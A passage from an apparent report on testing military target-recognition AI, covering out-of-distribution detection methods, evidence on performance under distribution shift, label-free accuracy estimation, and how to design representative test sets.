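Tamang and colleagues argue that a model needs to generalise to altered images of known classes and reject images of new classes. These aims can conflict. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), one network was also trained to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. A military model trained this way might detect more new types of launcher but misidentify more snow-covered tanks.

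Hodge and colleagues also distinguish inputs outside a system's intended use from inputs within it that the developers should have covered but didn't. For a car built for European roads, a Chinese traffic sign is an example of the first and a rare European sign is an example of the second. With a military model, the remedy for the first problem is to limit where commanders use it, and the remedy for the second is to add more data.

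### How the main scores work

Most detectors score how familiar an input is and flag it if the score is too low. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model assigns to its top class. It requires no extra computation, but it would miss the launcher that the model classified as a tank with 98% probability.

The energy score also uses the overall size of the class scores:

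energy = −log(e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

Lower energy means a more familiar input. An input with class scores of 10 and 8 gets the same 88% top-class probability as one with scores of 2 and 0, but their energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so a threshold of −5 would flag only the second. That threshold would still miss the launcher, whose scores of 8 and 4 give an energy of −8.0.

Other methods measure distance between features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features z with the average features μ of each class and keeps the smallest result:

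distance = smallest value over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ records how much the features normally vary around their class averages. Suppose one feature varies independently of the others. If it typically varies by 2 units, a gap of 4 units adds (4/2)², or 4, to the distance. If it typically varies by only half a unit, the same gap adds 64.

Nearest-neighbour detection compares a new image with individual training images rather than with class averages. The developer passes the training images through the network, scales each image's feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from each vector to its k-th nearest neighbour. The developer might choose a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below. The system flags a new image if its feature vector is further than this threshold from the k-th nearest training vector.

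OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method, adds an "unknown" class to the softmax calculation. It has four steps:

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. This gives a probability F that a new image at a certain distance is an outlier.
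3. For a new image, multiply each leading class score by 1 − rF, where r is a weight that is largest for the top class. Add up everything removed and make it the score for "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all the scores, and reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is too low.

In the launcher example, suppose F is 0.9 for "tank" and 0.5 for "truck", with weights of 1 and 0.5. The "tank" score falls from 8 to 0.8 and the "truck" score from 4 to 3. "Unknown" gets the 8.2 points removed from them, which gives it a probability of about 99%.

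Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 photographs of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 artificial fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these images correctly than softmax with the best threshold. It was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images, but a system in war is much less likely to encounter those than a new vehicle.

### Thresholds, AUROC and false positives

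A developer usually sets the threshold so that the system accepts a chosen share of known objects, often 95%. This share is the recall. The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts as known at that threshold.

Here, AUROC (the ranking measure used earlier for malware detectors) is the chance that a random known object scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a usable threshold. In *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), the best model had an AUROC of 92.6% on photographs of nearly identical dwarf statues. At a threshold that accepted 90% of the known statues, it also accepted 21.6% of the unknown ones.

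Unknown objects are usually rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are of unknown types, and its FPR95 is 60%. It flags as unknown 495 known vehicles and 40 that really are unknown, so about one flag in 13 is correct, and it labels the other 60 unknown vehicles as known types. If the enemy deploys a new type and unknown vehicles rise to 10% of the total, nearly half the flags are correct, but the system labels 600 unknown vehicles as known types.

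Published figures can also benefit from a threshold that could not have been set before testing. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a study of recognising transmitters by their signals, therefore distinguishes two measures. One uses a threshold chosen from the scores of known signals in the test data. The other uses a threshold fixed beforehand on data from the original receiver, which is the kind a fielded system needs.

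### Results on radar images

Researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tested what happens to a fixed threshold. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated SAMPLE radar images with heavy added noise. They set a nearest-neighbour threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images, then tried four of the networks on other data:

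| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured images from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | – |
| Random noise | 100% | – |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the measured ones, even though the networks classified the clean images better. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is not a good proxy for how well a model will perform. The detector's perfect results in the last two rows make it useful for catching broken inputs, but the experiment included no unfamiliar vehicle, so it doesn't show whether the detector would flag a new launcher.

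A better test leaves out real target types. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, did this with cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers in two collections of satellite radar images. They removed one class from training, then measured how well several scores separated it from the other two. They used six pre-trained models, and the table gives the best model's AUROC in each case:

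| Unknown class | Collection (pixel size) | Softmax | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip (about 1.5 m) | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 42.1% | 66.3% |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip (about 20 m) | 45.8% | 57.9% |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 58.4% | 48.0% |

The distance score detected unknown tankers well in one collection but did worse than guessing in the other, where an AUROC below 50% means that it tended to rate unknown ships as more familiar than known ones. Pixel size may be part of the reason, because a 200-metre tanker is over 130 pixels long in the sharper images but about 10 in the coarser ones, where it could easily resemble a cargo ship. Even these figures overstate what a navy could expect, since they come from the best of six models and a navy could not pick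 the best model for a ship it had never seen. Awais and colleagues did not test thresholds, so their results don't show how many unknown ships a working system would miss.

High accuracy on known classes did not guarantee good detection of unknown ones. When cargo ships were the unknown class in FUSARShip, one model classified 97% of the other ships correctly, but no model's AUROC for detecting cargo ships exceeded 63%. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reports that methods with higher accuracy on known MSTAR vehicles also tended to detect unknown ones better. The two findings are compatible because the MSTAR experiment compared methods on one set of unknown vehicles, while the ship experiment varied which class was unknown.

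The MSTAR experiment trained on seven vehicle types and treated the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as unknown. Scheirer and colleagues have a formula for how open such a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + classes to identify))

Openness is 9% with seven training classes, ten test classes and seven classes to identify. With 90 unfamiliar vehicle types in the field instead of three, it would be 63%. MSTAR's backgrounds raise another doubt, because a detector might flag the T-72 in response to unfamiliar grass rather than the vehicle itself.

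Researchers are also developing open-set methods for other sensors. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022), Safaei, VS and colleagues added a yes-or-no classifier for each known category. Their method outperformed many earlier ones on DSIAC, a US defence collection of vehicle images. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) adapts OpenMax to identify drones by their radio signals.

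### When the unknown resembles a known class

Unknown targets are hardest to detect when they closely resemble known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for the two overlapped. Similarly, a model can learn to tell T-72s from trucks without learning the details that distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, a later tank based on it.

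OpenMax has the same weakness. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unknown type of shark may look too much like a known one for OpenMax to reject it. Gaps in a reference library make such confusion more likely. If the library has no images of a vehicle type from the current viewing angle, a network tends to label that vehicle as a type that does have them. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) treats confident errors on unknown objects that resemble known ones as a separate problem. It reports a method that substantially reduced these errors in tests on civilian image collections, without rejecting more known objects.

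Li and colleagues also measured how much of the problem a better score could solve. They trained a simple classifier on the network's features, using labelled examples of both known and unknown images, which no real detector would have. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups. Larger models did better, but even the very large DINOv2 ViT-G/14 left an error of over 5% on the hardest set.

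### Who chooses the unknowns

To test a detector of unknown objects, testers have to choose examples, and these may not represent the ones it will meet in use. If it flags 95% of unfamiliar civilian lorries in testing, that is weak evidence that it would flag a launcher built on the chassis of a familiar army truck.

The choice of unknown images affects the detector's design as well as its score. Li and colleagues found that the features most useful for detecting one set of unknown images made other sets harder to detect. Adding an "other" class to the training data had the same limitation. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", and it recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Bendale and Boult used a sample of unknown images to set OpenMax's overall sensitivity, but note that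 no experiment can optimise a threshold over all possible unknowns.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They call detection learnable if a method's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of known examples grows. One method must achieve this for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible in general when known and unknown inputs can overlap. For example, if a new launcher sometimes produces the same radar image as a truck, the best way to classify that image depends on how common the launcher is, which cannot be learned from images of known vehicles.

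In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that ruling out overlap is not enough either. Any finite set of tank images leaves gaps, and a new image that falls in a gap could show a different vehicle or a tank in an unrecorded pose.

They also prove that detection becomes learnable if a further assumption holds, such as that the density of known inputs, or of unknown ones, changes gradually. Another such assumption is that unknown inputs are always more than some fixed distance τ from all known ones. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown object, and it rejects fewer known ones as training images are added. But nobody knows τ for a vehicle they have never seen. Halving τ also multiplies the number of training images needed to cover the known inputs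 by roughly 2^d in a space with d dimensions, which is about 1,000 for ten dimensions.

### What a partial alarm is worth

A detector that misses many unknown objects can still be useful if someone checks what it flags. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 535 of the 10,000 vehicles, including 40 of the 100 unknown ones. An analyst who checked 535 vehicles at random would expect to find only about five unknown ones. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take about four and a half hours.

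The 60% FPR95 in that example is realistic for ordinary photographs, since Li and colleagues found an average above 60% for softmax, energy and similar scores across 14 models. The gain could nearly disappear for close lookalikes.

Rainey and colleagues' results also give some support to partial alarms. On measured images from similar angles, their four networks were right on 76–92% of unflagged images and 52–78% of flagged ones. The flagged images made up 16–32% of the total but contained 23–56% of the errors, about one and a half times as many as a random selection of the same size would. These were errors on known vehicles, so the benefit for new types could be larger or smaller.

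The benefit depends on whether analysts keep checking the images that the alarm doesn't flag. If they stop, the 60 missed vehicles will get less scrutiny than before. The alarm should therefore prompt extra checks without replacing existing ones, and a weapon should not be cleared to fire just because the alarm didn't go off.

Bendale and Boult suggest several ways to handle rejected inputs. A person can label them so that the model learns the new class, or the system can consult another sensor. Lightly blurring the image can also remove noise, and in one case this allowed OpenMax to identify a shark it had first rejected. For a possible new launcher, data from another sensor would usually be better evidence than a processed copy of the same image.

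### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so a user can search for an object by typing its name or description. If intelligence officers know that a new launcher has eight wheels and two long tubes, they could search for it before they have any training images.

Open-vocabulary detectors have not worked well on aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five of them on 3,592 images with 80 types of object, without giving them any aerial training examples. The best one, OWLv2, had an F1 score of 27.6% and a false-positive rate of 69%. Cutting the list of names from 80 to an average of 3.2 improved results fifteenfold, so choosing the right name was much of the difficulty. But analysts can shorten the list that much only if they already know roughly what the image contains. Performance also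 varied between datasets, with an F1 score of 53% on DIOR and 12% on FAIR1M.

Other military sensors have less suitable training data. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) explains that infrared images and matching descriptions are scarce and lack variety, and introduces a larger dataset and a model trained on it. For radar, Shaya found in early tests that features from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and from its radar version SARCLIP did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. Shaya tested both models without further training, which could narrow the gap. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes work on a model that could answer an analyst's questions about radar images.

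Searching by description also doesn't help find a target that nobody knows exists. The model still compares the image with the names on its list, so it needs a rejection threshold like any other classifier. In the dwarf-statue experiment, CLIP accepted 67.4% of unknown statues at a threshold that accepted 90% of known ones. DINOv3, which learned from images without text, accepted 21.6%.

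## What civilian machine learning shows about shift

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss too many of them to guarantee performance in the field, so buyers still need to know how far they can rely on a test score. Civilian researchers are better placed than armed forces to study this because their data are open and they can run hundreds of models on the same images before and after a shift.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

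ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a second test set by repeating the steps that produced the first. They took photographs from the same website and roughly the same period, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

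Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of tuning on the old test + real difference between the image sets + sampling noise

With 10,000 images, noise accounts for about 1 point at most. If developers had gradually tuned their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. Across all the models:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

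The remaining explanation is that the images themselves differed. When the team kept only the easiest photographs from its pool of candidates, the models nearly regained their original scores. Scores on a military test could likewise shift by ten points, even with the same cameras and targets, if annotators were a little stricter about which frames to keep.

### Satellite images by year and region

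Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. One contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. The model learned from images taken between 2002 and 2013, then faced new locations from the same years and from 2016 to 2018:

| Region | Accuracy, 2002–13 | Accuracy, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
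| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than 7 points, but accuracy in Africa fell by 37 points. Evaluators could not have predicted this from a regional breakdown of the older images, because Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy on those images.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from a prevalence shift, since the African images show more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A shortage of training images is a weaker explanation, because Oceania also had few training images and its accuracy fell much less. A new satellite sensor came into service in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping when the sensor was introduced.

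The newer images might also be harder to classify. To check, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 onwards. Its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% on the newer images, compared with 32.3% for the first model. At least 16 points of the loss therefore came from training on only older images. Three training methods meant to make models more robust did no better than ordinary training, with worst-region accuracy of 30.0–31.7%.

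WILDS shows how large such losses can be, but not how common they are, because its makers chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out several datasets in which a shift did little harm, including one on object recognition for self-driving cars across different places.

### A tumour detector at a new hospital

Another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, contains small images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to identify whether each shows a tumour. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on images from the hospitals used in training and 70.3% on images from a new hospital. Guessing would give about 50%. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so moving to a new hospital is much like changing a sensor.

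Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, warn that a network can do well on several outside datasets, such as those from other hospitals, and still fail on the next. Outside datasets differ in many unrecorded ways, so a pass doesn't reveal why the network succeeded. Pohjonen and colleagues recommend also altering the test images in known ways, such as blurring them or changing their colours, so that the cause of any drop in performance is clear.

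They then trained networks on images with two to five random changes each. These networks performed similarly on altered images, outside datasets and clinical cases, and their AUROC was up to 50 points higher than that of networks trained by standard methods. The approach suits differences in stains and scanners because developers can guess how colours and sharpness will vary. It might also help with a new thermal camera, but randomly altering images of known vehicles can't teach a model what a new launcher looks like.

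### Accuracy on the line

A large drop does less harm if a buyer can predict it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy before a shift against their accuracy after it. In many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. For 219 models on the two ImageNet tests, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in the new scores (an R² of 0.996). For 162 models on the WILDS satellite images, R² was 0.984.

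The lines were straightest after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The relation is then:

accuracy after the shift ≈ Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b)

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model that scores 80% before the shift would score 72% after it, and one that scores 99% would score 95%. A buyer could label field images once, run several existing models on them to find a and b, and then forecast a new model's field accuracy from its test score.

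The line is much better at separating good models from bad ones than at ranking close competitors. If accuracies after the shift have a standard deviation of 10 points, an R² of 0.984 leaves a typical error of about 1.3 points, and finalists in a competition may differ by less than that. For example, the top model on the original ImageNet test came third on the new one.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

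On Camelyon17, accuracy at the familiar hospitals had no useful linear relationship with accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Training on heavily altered images reduced this spread but did not remove it. Miller and colleagues suspect that the spread arises partly because images from the same slide are similar, much as near-duplicate video frames make a test set less informative than its size suggests.

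Their mathematical model suggests when to expect a line. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds' centres in a random direction. A linear classifier measures position along only one direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random move is almost perpendicular to that direction, so it hardly affects the classifier. With probability 1 − δ, the classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most:

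(size of the move / spread of the clouds) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

If data with 10,000 dimensions shifted in a random direction by twice its spread, and nothing else changed, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy would, with 95% probability, stay within about 0.3 points of that figure. An opponent who knew the classifier could choose the direction of a shift of the same size and reduce its accuracy to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

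Later work found that the relation can reverse, so that models with better test scores do worse after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. For example, a network may memorise a mislabelled truck by its mud stains, which does little harm until muddy vehicles become common. Military labels are often noisy, so this exception deserves attention.

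*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 correctly labelled photographs on which models that did better on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of small images, did worse. The researchers chose the photographs to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show that such sets are common. But an enemy also has some choice over what a model sees, so such sets could matter in military use even if they are rare.

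A related question is whether success after one shift predicts success after another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) sets out a way to test this for language models. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so the method first removes what the ordinary test score explains. In the simplest case this gives a partial correlation:

(r_AB − r_A × r_B) / √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between scores on shifted tests A and B, and r_A and r_B are their correlations with the ordinary score. If snow and jungle scores correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.95 with the ordinary score, the partial correlation is about −0.03. A good result in snow would then add almost nothing to a jungle forecast that already uses the ordinary score.

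### Equal scores, different behaviour

Underspecification means that many different models fit the training data equally well. For instance, a network that recognises the vehicle and one that relies on the background can get the same test score, and chance events in training can decide which one the developer ends up with.

Rainey and colleagues measured this for radar. They trained 50 networks on the same simulated vehicle images, changing only the random starting values of the parameters:

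| Test images | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 87.7% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Measured images from similar angles | 69.9% | 78.9% | 86.5% |
| Measured images from a steeper angle | 10.5% | 53.9% | 95.6% |

The steeper set has only 114 images, but sampling noise of about 5 points can't explain a range of 85. The set also contains only two of the ten vehicle types, so a network that happened to favour those two could look better than it was.

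Underspecification isn't always this severe. Across eight of the WILDS datasets, the standard deviation between training runs averaged 2.6 points after the shift and 2.0 before it. Koh and colleagues suggest that their datasets helped by providing training images from several settings and a separate shifted set for choosing among models. A buyer can check how much runs vary by asking the developer to train several copies and report the range of their scores on shifted data, since a single delivered network gives only one score from that range.

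### What large pre-trained models changed

Pre-training on a large general collection usually raises accuracy both before and after a shift. To tell whether it also makes a model more robust, researchers measure how far the model rises above the line:

effective robustness = actual accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the line predicts

On the ImageNet line, a model that scores 80% on the old test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 75% instead, its effective robustness is the difference, 6.4 points.

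In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that pre-training satellite-image models on ImageNet raised their accuracy on both original and shifted data, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, pre-trained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new ground camera but matters less when every image comes from overhead.

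Another experiment tested models trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was lower on a remake of CIFAR-10 than on the original, but the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from fitting the original images too closely, and part comes from the remake being harder for current models.

A model can also rise above the line because its pre-training included images like those in the shifted test. A snow test contains little that is new for a vision-language model trained on thousands of web photographs of tanks in snow. The model's advantage is real, but it may disappear with a vehicle that nobody has photographed. Testers can check for this with unpublished images recorded after the pre-training data were collected.

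Studies from 2025 and 2026 found large drops in performance on overhead imagery, even with pre-training. All of Tamazyan and colleagues' models did poorly on unfamiliar wavelength bands, and Tsourveloudis's open-vocabulary detectors did poorly on aerial images. These tests don't separate robustness from familiarity, but the models scored too low for either to have helped much.

*OODBench* (2026) adds that shifted images differ from images that are merely hard. For large vision-language models, losses on different samples of hard photographs had correlations above 0.9, but the correlation between losses on hard and shifted photographs was −0.65. Making a test harder therefore does not replace testing on shifted data.

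### Estimating accuracy without labels

Armed forces often have plenty of field images but few labels, so methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled images are attractive. The simplest assumes that accuracy falls as much as average confidence does:

estimated field accuracy = test accuracy − (average confidence in the test − average confidence in the field)

One way to estimate a model's accuracy in the field is to subtract the drop in its average confidence from its test accuracy. If test accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 92% in the test to 80% in the field, the estimate is 78%. A refinement sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test images above it equals the test accuracy, then uses the share of field images above that threshold as the estimate. Both methods fail when a model is confidently wrong, as the US Air Force's missile-recognition program was.

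A second approach runs several models and counts how often they agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy closely follows a line, agreement between models follows almost the same one. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so an evaluator can estimate a and b from agreement and use them to forecast accuracy. Where accuracy had no clear line, as on Camelyon17, agreement had none either, so the lack of a line in agreement gives some warning that the forecast is unsafe. But models can agree perfectly and all be wrong, for example if every one of them mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one.

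Other methods measure the distance between datasets. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, trained a network to detect aircraft in overhead images of Southern California. Its accuracy fell from nearly 98% there to nearly 85% in Northern California, raising the error rate about sevenfold. Yet the measured distance between batches of images was only 7% greater between the two regions (5.97) than within Southern California (5.60). Rainey and colleagues also found distance a poor guide to accuracy. Across their 50 networks, the share of images that looked familiar was significantly related to accuracy in only one of four radar image sets, where it explained about 13% of the variation.

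The broadest comparison so far is by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, who tried ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 models. They measured how well each method ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one. Four methods on four of the datasets illustrate the problem:

| Method | Artificially damaged photos | Satellite images | New hospital | Waterbirds on land |
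|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average confidence | 0.88 | 0.17 | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Agreement between models | 0.99 | 0.86 | −0.64 | 0.47 |
| Distance between predicted and earlier labels | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.96 |

All four did well on artificial damage, such as added noise, which earlier studies had mostly used. None did well in every column. The −0.96 probably arose because that test contained only waterbirds, while the earlier data also included land birds. The more waterbirds a model recognised, the less its answers resembled the earlier mix. A sudden increase in tanks could cause the method to fail in the same way.

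*ALSA* (2025) presents a newer method whose average error stayed below 10% on every dataset tested, while each older method exceeded 10% on at least one. The paper also acknowledges that no method can be right under all conditions. For example, unlabelled images can't reveal a pure concept shift, as when an army lends its T-72 recogniser to an ally that drives the same tank.

Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, points out that all these methods also need images from the field, so they can't be used to warn anyone before deployment. He proposes estimating accuracy in advance for every combination of named conditions. Five conditions with four values each make 1,024 combinations, too many to label separately, so his method uses results from some combinations to estimate accuracy for the others.

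### What carries over to defence

The finding that a good test score can hide a large loss of performance applies well to military AI, because military data show the same thing. The advice to report results by subgroup and to compare several training runs also applies well. The 50 radar networks show that underspecification also occurs with military targets.

The finding that models keep their ranking under shift is less dependable. Among the landmine detectors that Lekhak and colleagues trained in Italy, the one with the best recall there fell well behind another on the American images. A buyer can use the test score to discard clearly weak models, but should compare the rest on data from the place where they are expected to be used.

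Forecasting from a fitted line also requires large samples. The line for satellite images was based on 162 models and a test set of 22,108 labelled images from later years. With only 100 independent field targets, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to show how closely the models follow a line. Cody and colleagues note that collecting more data can mean flying over hostile territory.

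The classes in these civilian tests also stayed the same. The satellite models, for example, had 62 types of site to recognise throughout. But an army may meet a launcher that is not among its model's classes, and a forecast from the line does not cover such a target.

The biggest difference between civilian and military shift is that an enemy can cause it deliberately, for example by changing its camouflage after seeing which vehicles get hit. Malware is a closer civilian parallel than photographs or tissue because its writers also adapt, whereas hospitals don't choose their stains to defeat a tumour detector. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data depends on the shift being independent of the classifiers, which is no longer true when an enemy studies them.

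A few labelled field examples are therefore worth more than an elaborate estimate without labels. Suppose the line predicts 85% accuracy but true accuracy is 70%. With 50 independent labelled targets, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the 15-point shortfall would usually be noticeable. If true accuracy were 80%, detecting the 5-point shortfall with similar confidence would take roughly 340 targets.

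## Building and reporting a test that matches the field

A small labelled sample from the field can show that a test score is misleading, but testers often get that sample after troops have started using the model. Testers can avoid some misleading scores by planning the test set before anyone collects images.

### Conditions, factors and frequencies

The plan begins with a statement of where and how an armed force will use the model. "Identify vehicles from drones" is too vague to test. A usable statement might limit the model to 20 types of vehicle, two named cameras, northern European farmland and forest, and the months from November to March. Testers can use these limits to decide which recordings belong in the test, and users can later check whether a mission falls within them.

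Testers then list the factors that could change an image. Brown and colleagues suggest characteristics of the target (size, colour, material), of the sensor (location, bandwidth, sensitivity) and of the environment (background clutter, time of day, weather). Viewing angle and camouflage belong on the list too. A factor is useful only if testers can record its value for every image. A drone can log the time, its position and the camera angle automatically, but a person usually has to look at the picture to note a camouflage net.

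Each condition also needs an expected frequency. Brown and colleagues advise evaluators to consult experts and review intelligence on how likely each kind of input is, and to adjust the test set when their understanding of the threat changes. Estimating each factor separately can produce large errors when factors are correlated. If half of all missions take place in winter and half take place over snow, treating the two as independent gives an estimate of 25% for snowy winter missions, when the true share may be close to 50%.

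Some of the images will come from exercises, some from allies and some from simulation. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that contractor, developmental and operational tests in the United States have different organisers and different degrees of realism. It argues for combining their evidence, and illustrates the idea with a system that detects enemy targets. A simple way to combine a simulated result with a field result is to weight each by its reliability:

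weight of the field result = b² / (b² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the field result and b is the typical bias of the simulation. With 100 independent field images and an accuracy near 80%, s is 4 points. In the Salsa simulator experiments, the simulated test overstated accuracy by almost 7 points. If b is 7 points, the field result gets 75% of the weight, and adding more simulated images would not reduce that share.

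### Holding out whole conditions

Testers learn more about how a model performs in new conditions by holding out a whole terrain, camera or month from training than by holding out random images. Brown and colleagues recommend a form of cross-validation that holds out entire categories. With six terrains, a developer trains on five, tests on the sixth and repeats until each terrain has been held out once. The average score estimates accuracy on a new terrain, and the spread of scores shows how much that accuracy could vary. Results can differ greatly from those on a random split. On ATRNet-STAR, the same kind of network scored 90.8% on a random split and 22.8% on new scenes.

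Six terrains are a small sample, however many images each contains. If accuracy varies between terrains with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average across six terrains has a standard error of about 5 points. The next war could also be fought on terrain that differs from all six more than they differ from one another.

Another limit of rotation is that developers usually train the final model on all six terrains, which leaves no unfamiliar terrain to test it on. The rotated scores therefore describe the training method. To score the delivered model on unfamiliar terrain, an evaluator has to withhold one terrain permanently, which may be a serious loss for training if no similar images exist.

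Brown and colleagues also want developers to predict their model's test score in advance. A large gap between the predicted and measured scores can reveal a problem before the model reaches troops. If a developer predicts 92% and the evaluator measures 70%, the model may have overfitted, or the developer's data may differ from the evaluator's.

### Why full coverage is impossible

Suppose the statement of use covers six terrains, four seasons, three light levels, four sensors, five viewing angles and 20 targets:

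6 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 28,800 combinations

By the 3/n rule, showing that the error rate is below 1% in every combination would take about 8.6 million independent trials with no errors. Some combinations are pointless to test, such as a daylight camera in total darkness, but removing them still leaves thousands of combinations.

Software engineers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. Most software faults appear when one or two settings take particular values. Engineers therefore often test for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different factors appears in at least one test case. The example has 631 such pairs, and one test case covers 15 of them. The 20 targets and six terrains alone form 120 pairs, and each case contains only one target and one terrain, so the test needs at least 120 cases. With careful planning, 120 cases are enough, which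 is 0.4% of all the combinations.

A recognition model needs more than one image per case. A software fault usually appears every time the settings that trigger it occur, but a model that misses 40% of tanks in forest will pass a test on a single forest image 60% of the time. With 20 independent recordings for each of the 120 cases, the test has 2,400 recordings. Forest and thermal infrared would occur together in about five cases, or 100 recordings, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 4 points. One type of tank in forest would occur in a single case, and with only 20 recordings the standard error would be about 9 points.

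Pairwise coverage can also miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. For example, a thermal camera may lose one type of vehicle only at dawn. Targets, light levels and sensors form 240 three-way combinations, and 120 cases can include at most half of them. Covering every three-way combination of the six factors would take at least 600 cases.

### Comparing training data with the field

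The same list of conditions can reveal how much of the field is new to a model. Set-difference coverage counts the pairs of conditions that occur in one dataset but not in another:

set-difference coverage = pairs in the field but not in training / pairs in the field

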